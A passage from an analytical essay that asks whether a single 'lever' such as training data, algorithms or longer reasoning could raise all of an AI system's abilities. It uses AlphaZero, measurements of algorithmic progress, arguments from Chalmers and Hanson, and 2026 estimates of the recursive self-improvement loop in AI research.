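A developer who can't find one subject that improves everything could train a model on many kinds of tasks and hope that it learns something common to them. Much of this work uses environments, which are simulated settings where a model acts and then receives the result and a reward. For example, an environment might imitate an airline's booking system and reward the model for changing a passenger's flight correctly.

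Variety does help beyond the training tasks. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models practised using software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments, and those trained in more environments scored higher on unfamiliar tool-use tasks. The paper describes a smaller gain at the end as diminishing returns, but the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four kinds of coding environment improved more in mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests.

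The kind of variety in training data affects which abilities improve. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment in which robots practised with one object in up to 16 scenes. Their success with that object in new scenes rose by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. With new objects, they did worse than before training, and only one of the two methods made up the loss as the number of scenes grew. Practising with several objects, each in one scene, worked better for new objects.

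*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction for language models, between adding tasks to a world with fixed rules and building worlds with different rules. It argues that general agents need the latter, because today's agents usually train in a narrow set of environments and often fail badly when the rules change.

Post-training data therefore meet some of the conditions for a lever better than others. Developers can choose the data, and a good choice raises several abilities at once. Training on mathematics, for example, also improved science and programming without separate work on either. But no subject in these experiments improved everything, and some of the training made other abilities worse. The gains also tended to shrink as the new task became harder or less like the old ones, which is a poor sign for untested abilities. All of the controlled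 experiments on language models used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models may generalise better. However, Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so that increase in size alone did not remove it.

### One algorithm for three games

A learning algorithm could be general even if nothing learned on one task carries over to another. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was applied to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

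AlphaZero has a neural network that looks at a position and produces two things: a list p with a probability for each possible move, and an estimate v of how the game will end. A search procedure uses the network to explore the most promising lines of play and arrives at a better list of probabilities, π. The program plays against itself by following π. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

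(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is how the game actually ended. The first term improves the network's forecasts, the second moves its choice of moves towards what the search found, and the third keeps the parameters small. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular game.

AlphaZero, given only the rules and starting from random play, overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. It overtook the shogi champion Elmo in under two hours and an earlier version of AlphaGo in eight. Thousands of specialised chips generated the practice games. In a hundred games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest. The algorithm, the network design and almost all of the settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go.

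However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The layers that take in the position and output the moves also had to be different for each game.

AlphaZero is therefore evidence that one algorithm can master many tasks, and evidence against the claim that mastering one task brings mastery of others. People discussing general intelligence can easily confuse the two claims. Someone who knew nothing about chess could make all three programs stronger by improving the algorithm, which comes close to a lever in the learning process. But each program would have to be retrained before it played any better. The algorithm also suits only a narrow set of tasks, which excludes problems such as finding out whether a new medicine works. It needs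 exact rules, so that it can play millions of games against itself, and a clear result at the end of each game.

Language models share more of the work of learning across subjects, because one training run covers many of them. A better algorithm could make the next model better at law, chemistry and programming together, as long as it helps with all three.

### Architectures and optimisers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measures how much particular inventions have improved the training of language models. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old algorithm needs computation C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. A gain of 10 would improve a model as much as using ten times the training computation.

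An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. To see where it came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed inventions from a small modern model one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain, so their effects partly overlapped.

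Unlike the others, two changes brought gains that grew with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, in which the network can compare any token directly with any earlier one. The gain was 7.9-fold for weak models and 29-fold for stronger ones, and it extrapolates to about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. The other was training models on more text for their size, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla, because developers had been using too little. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at the budgets of 2023, and the two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

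These totals are uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures require a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the gap. The study didn't test improvements in training text. It cites one collection whose creators claim a tenfold gain, although most older web collections are within a factor of three of one another.

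Gundlach and colleagues measured loss rather than scores on separate tasks, so their study doesn't show whether better algorithms help all abilities equally. But if models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, as some research suggests, then a better architecture acts much like extra computation. Like extra computation, it would raise most abilities, at different rates and with the same kinds of exceptions. Better architectures and optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters during training) would then largely meet the condition that gains need no separate work on each ability. They would come about as close as scale does to meeting the condition that every ability rises.

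Whether this lever keeps working beyond the observed range seems to depend partly on computation. The gain from Transformers grew with scale, which is encouraging, but developers had to keep adding computation to get it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computation could therefore slow algorithmic progress too. They add that an invention's benefit may show only in a large experiment, so a system searching for better algorithms might need a great deal of computation to recognise them.

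Measured progress can also be misleading because it depends on the baseline. If a developer adopts mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and then trains ever larger models with it, the efficiency gain over ordinary Transformers stays at about a factor of 2. Compared with LSTMs, the models seem to become 63% more efficient every year, although the developer has invented nothing since the first model. A single efficiency figure also misses some advances that Gundlach and colleagues list, such as methods that make training more stable or teach a model to follow instructions, so even progress in learning algorithms isn't one quantity.

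### Longer reasoning

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of reasoning models is equivalent to using ten times the pretraining computation, but these models use much more computation for every answer. The figure is an average, and the benefit is uneven. As Krakauer observed, the general factor may even have weakened when such models appeared.

If longer reasoning helped with everything, reinforcement learning should lengthen a model's answers in every domain, since it rewards whatever works. Cheng and colleagues found that answers grew longer in mathematics and science, stayed about the same length in simulation, and became shorter in code, logic and tables. The models in that experiment could write at most 8,000 tokens, so training couldn't have rewarded reasoning longer than that. LIMO learned long reasoning from 817 solutions, and this did help in science and logic.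 Huan and colleagues' supervised model also learned long reasoning from mathematics, but its score on factual accuracy fell from 35.7% to 2.3%.

Longer reasoning has some of the properties of a lever, because developers can easily increase it and it carries over to new subjects without separate training. It mainly helps with problems that can be solved by working through steps and checking them. It can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as the date of an obscure battle. Research on inverse scaling also found that models do worse on some tasks when they reason for longer.

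### Covering enough domains instead

A defender of premise 3 could accept all this and reply that it makes little practical difference. If developers can train a model on every kind of task that matters, it will be good at all of them, even if skill at one doesn't carry over to another. The writer Steve Newman, quoted by Epoch AI, asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution". A task is in distribution if the training data include others much like it.

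The experiments give this reply considerable support. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 problems from each of their six domains, and it did about as well in every domain as a specialist trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Yang and colleagues found that training on an even mixture beat training on any single domain, even on that domain's own tests. The training also took modest compute by industry standards. Cheng and colleagues trained their final 32-billion-parameter model on 92,000 problems in about three days, using 160 processors.

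Preparing the problems took more work than the training time suggests. Cheng and colleagues started with 685,000 examples and discarded most of them as duplicates, errors or problems of unsuitable difficulty. They also needed a way to check answers in each domain. A program could compare mathematics answers with the correct ones and run the model's code on test cases, but for science they needed another language model to judge whether the answer matched. Many valuable tasks, such as writing a business plan or developing a new scientific theory, have no such quick check.

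Coverage also helps less with tasks outside the training domains. Cheng and colleagues left two general tests, IFEval and LiveBench, out of those domains. Their broadly trained 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on both than a competing model trained mostly on science and mathematics, although it scored much higher on logic and code. The 32-billion-parameter version scored about 6 points higher than competing models on LiveBench and matched the best of them on IFEval.

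This hardly matters to most customers, who want help with known tasks. It matters more for an intelligence explosion, in which machines are supposed to go beyond what people have already done. Epoch AI's author doubts that there is a limit in principle to what developers can cover, but adds that in the contingent world they have to pay for every improvement, so progress stops when the investment does. However, some of the work of extending coverage no longer needs people. The tool-use environments in *EnvFactory* and the four kinds of coding problem that helped Llama with mathematics were synthetic, and a system that could build good training tasks for an unfamiliar subject could extend its own coverage.

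## Whether the loop needs a single lever

A system that could write its own training tasks for unfamiliar subjects might keep improving even if no single quantity lay behind its abilities. Premise 3 may therefore matter less to the argument than it seems. To find out, we need to ask separately whether a single lever would be enough for an intelligence explosion and whether an explosion could happen without one.

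### A lever without an explosion

Suppose that premise 3 is true. A single number, A, determines how well a system does everything, and the system puts all its effort into raising A. A common equation for this is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly a higher A speeds up further gains. Let A start at 1, and let k be 0.1 per month. After five years, A is 7 if r is 0, 16 if r is 1/2, and 403 if r is 1. If r is 1.2, A becomes infinite after 50 months. The same lever can therefore produce steady progress or an explosion.

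*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines this equation and some alternatives. Its author doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and argues that even in a model, A can become infinite only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every new system took three months to train, A would stay finite at every date, however large the gain in each round.

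The value of r depends on how research responds to more effort. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do research as well as people. A fixed stock of chips, C, can then run C × A researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.8, r would be 0.7 and growth would be slower than exponential.

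In this model, the number of researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an efficiency explosion. A loop of this kind doesn't need premise 3.

When Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of them had focused on it. Thorstad later did, and if his doubts about growth are right, the argument would fail even if raising one quantity could improve everything.

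### Hanson's theory of betterness

In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who discovers the basics of a grand unified theory of betterness. This person uses the theory to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After several rounds of this, the person can start a better business, win elections or build a better army, and may soon rule the world, so it would be very important for the discoverer to be nice.

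Hanson expects readers to find this silly, because "betterness" describes what people want and probably doesn't correspond to anything a theory could capture. He thinks people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in much the same way, to mean mental betterness. In his view, an intelligent thing has "a great many useful capabilities, not some particular specific capability". Making it broadly smarter means improving many of these, and there is generally no easy or fast way to do that.

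As an exception, Hanson allows that if a drug leaves someone hardly able to think, stopping it improves many mental abilities at once. Iodine supplements and lead reduction are real examples of this. He wants clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence exists before taking the fear seriously, though he does not call such a theory impossible.

One reader objected that the comparison between intelligence and betterness fails because only intelligence could have shared mechanisms. Many kinds of intelligent behaviour might depend on the same mechanisms, and improving those would improve them all. A better cup of tea and a better car have no shared mechanism that could be improved to make both better.

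The objection doesn't account for Hanson's restriction to mental betterness, but it does identify the factual question his argument depends on, which is whether mental abilities share machinery that somebody can improve. His essay offers little evidence about this beyond the observation that very general and useful theories are rare. Language models have since provided more, because larger models trained on more text do better at most tasks. The improvement is expensive and uneven, but broader than Hanson's essay would lead one to expect. Developers also achieved it without a grand theory of intelligence, and a self-improving system could likewise try changes and keep those that worked.

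Chalmers describes a similar parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. A superteacher is better than any existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hanson's complaint does not apply, because teaching is a fairly definite ability. Chalmers instead objects that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce the gains.

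Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He lists the common IQ factor among the facts that advocates of an explosion cite. He replies that many distinct brain modules contribute to each task, which would explain the factor without a single cause. This is a version of Thomson's sampling theory.

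The passage contains fifteen such points, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the citations behind them were weaker than Hanson's assertions. Hanson's claim that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research now looks doubtful, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute a large part of later progress to the Transformer. His view that hardware drives progress in algorithms has held up better, since the Transformer's advantage grows with computation. He mainly doubted that one small team could overtake the rest of the world within months, which leaves room for a broader acceleration across the industry.

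### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers had already shown how to state the argument without assuming that intelligence is one thing. His version uses two capacities. G is self-amplifying, which means that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it still. H is something people care about, such as scientific ability. The argument has three assumptions:

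- Increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G.
- People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
- A large enough increase in G always brings some given small increase in H.

Let G be programming ability, and suppose that people build a system 10% better at programming than they are. By the first assumption, that system can build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. Programming ability then rises a hundredfold within 49 rounds. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, it happens within 73 rounds.

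The assumption about H is weak, which makes it easier to accept but less useful. For example, H might rise by only one unit each time G rises tenfold. Enough programming ability would then bring any level of scientific ability, but raising H by ten units would require G to increase ten-billion-fold.

Chalmers describes G and H as correlated, but his definition requires more than a correlation in a sample. The relationship has to hold for all the systems the process creates, or at least for all systems of some suitable type. A correlation that arose only because today's developers tend to invest in both together would not be enough. Chalmers accepts that how closely such abilities are correlated is an open question.

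He also avoids the problem by arguing that G need not come with H if it comes with the ability to create systems that have H. An excellent designer of AI might be poor at chemistry and still build a system that is good at it. The designer would be doing the separate work on chemistry that developers do now, so chemistry could improve without a single lever. The designer would still need whatever that work requires, including ways to check answers in chemistry.

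### Abilities that raise one another

Chalmers adds that two capacities could jointly amplify themselves. Others have suggested something similar about larger bundles of abilities. The defender of Alexander who traced g to a shared neuron design accepted that AI systems probably have no general factor apart from raw computation, but thought the case for an explosion would be only slightly weaker if it relied on a bundle of abilities. The Twitter user Alexander was answering had called that version much weaker.

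Either could be right, depending on how the abilities affect one another. Let x be a system's coding ability and y its judgement about which experiments to run. Suppose that neither ability improves itself but each improves the other:

dx/dt = ky and dy/dt = kx.

Adding the two equations gives d(x + y)/dt = k(x + y), so the total grows exponentially. Subtracting them gives d(x − y)/dt = −k(x − y), so any gap between the two abilities shrinks toward zero. If both start at 1 and k is 0.1 per month, each reaches 403 after five years, just as the single quantity A did when r was 1.

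If nothing can raise judgement, y stays at 1. Coding then improves by 0.1 every month and reaches only 7 after five years.

A defender of premise 3 could correctly reply that x + y is a single quantity that grows exponentially. But x + y is a summary of the two abilities, like an economic index, and can't be raised directly to improve them. The loop would even create a general factor, as a result of the explosion rather than its cause. Because the gap between the abilities shrinks, scores on the two would be highly correlated across systems that had been running for different lengths of time. This is the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues, with couplings strong enough to produce the unlimited growth that they considered unrealistic for people.

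The two links can differ in strength. If judgement raises coding at a rate a and coding raises judgement at a rate b, both eventually grow at a rate of √(ab). With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 per month, the rate is 0.2 per month. Weakening either link slows growth, and if one is missing, growth is only linear.

Abilities outside the loop can also benefit from it. Suppose that better coding improves chemistry but chemistry does nothing for coding or judgement. Chemistry will still grow exponentially because coding does, and it plays the part of Chalmers's H. An ability that nothing in the loop affects will not improve, so this kind of explosion could leave a system superb at some things and ordinary at others.

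The equations also assume that improvements never get harder to find, but diminishing returns can slow a loop with several abilities just as they can slow a loop with one. If a 1% increase in one ability speeds up gains in the other by only 0.8%, each reaches about 52 after five years instead of 403.

### When one ability holds the others back

Research needs several abilities at once, and improving just one may not help much. Suppose coding becomes ten times better while judgement stays the same. The effect on research output depends on how the two combine. In the table, c is coding, j is judgement, and both start at 1. The last column assumes that each unit of research output improves coding by 0.1 per month, while judgement stays at 1.

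| How the abilities combine | Output | Output with coding ten times better | Coding after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only coding matters | c | 10 | 403 |
| Both count equally in a product | √(cj) | 3.2 | 16 |
| The times they take add up | 2/(1/c + 1/j) | 1.8 | 11 |
| The weaker one limits output | min(c, j) | 1 | 7 |

The third row describes a project with a day of coding followed by a day of deciding what to try next. Coding ten times as fast cuts the project from 2 days to 1.1, so output rises 1.8-fold, and even instant coding would only double output.

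If judgement became ten times better as well, output would rise tenfold in every row. A lever is attractive mainly because it would raise all the abilities together, so none of them would become a bottleneck. But research only needs improvement in the abilities that limit it. A loop that improved coding and judgement by separate means would work as well, even if the system's medical knowledge and powers of persuasion stayed the same.

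Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the arithmetic of the third row to algorithms. If training a model requires two processes and AI can speed up only one, progress is fast at first, then stalls when the other process takes up nearly all the computation. They call this a growth spurt. Progress can also stall because an algorithm is already close to its ceiling. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, no matter how capable the system that rewrites it is.

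### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, without more human researchers or chips. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The condition is

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of finding further improvements. It is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms also improve AI capabilities, an effect we call c, and those capabilities raise the rate of improvement, an effect we call b. The loop through AI itself therefore contributes b × c. If a were 0.4, b × c would have to be more than 0.6.

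This condition depends only on the capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, and the researchers think this is more likely in the near term. Progress might be fastest in mathematics, software and other fields where a computer can quickly check the answers. The researchers add that a narrow system might discover something that helps broadly, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

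To estimate the strength of the loop, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They rearrange the condition so that it depends on the product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1.
- The response of capabilities is about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
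- The response of research effort is the proportional increase in effort for each extra point on the index. Nobody has measured it well.

The last number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison with experience, using the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers had estimated in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. If they had gained nothing from the earlier model, the gain is about 9% per point, below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

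The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But AI that makes engineers more productive does not provide more chips for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

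Two of the researchers, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. In a note published by METR (2026), they describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They also do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a rapid and lasting acceleration.

Speed-ups on single tasks can be far larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a speed-up of about 52-fold on one task, in which Claude rewrote training code to run faster. Anthropic later found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research that it could attribute to AI. The company made both assessments itself, and they are compatible. If the rewritten code had accounted for half of all research work, making it 52 times faster would have raised the overall pace by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/52), or 1.96. If it had accounted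 for a tenth, the factor would have been 1.11.

A 52-fold speed-up also requires code that was at least 52 times slower than it had to be. METR tested AI models on code with much less room for improvement, taken from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, contestants had made it 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of about 4% per step. METR estimated that each further 1% had taken about 16 hours of human work, worth around $2,500, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models an advanced version of the code and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI agent to a robot that can pick the low-hanging fruit but leaves the higher branches to people.

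Coding and judgement seem to be improving at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for both. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The two measures have different units, and more lines of code are not always more useful work. But they suggest that judgement is also improving, so it may be too pessimistic to predict the linear growth that results when one ability cannot improve.

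Anthropic's failure to find a twofold acceleration in research does not settle whether raising one quantity would improve all of an AI's abilities. Research could have fallen short because judgement lagged behind coding. But even if all of Claude's abilities had risen together, a shortage of chips might have held research back. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. More able researchers would think of more experiments, but the supply of chips would still limit how fast they could run them.

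How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments, and an attempt to measure that from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy alternative, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If doubling either one alone would hardly help but doubling both would, the weaker input limits progress, as in the last row of the table.

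A company could eventually spend the income from one ability on chips or on improving other abilities, which would connect abilities that have no shared mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in a larger version of their model, where the loops can sustain an acceleration even if the loop through algorithms is too weak to do so. Correlated investment would then be part of the loop. But economic loops are slower than software improvements because somebody has to sell the product, build the data centres and collect the data.
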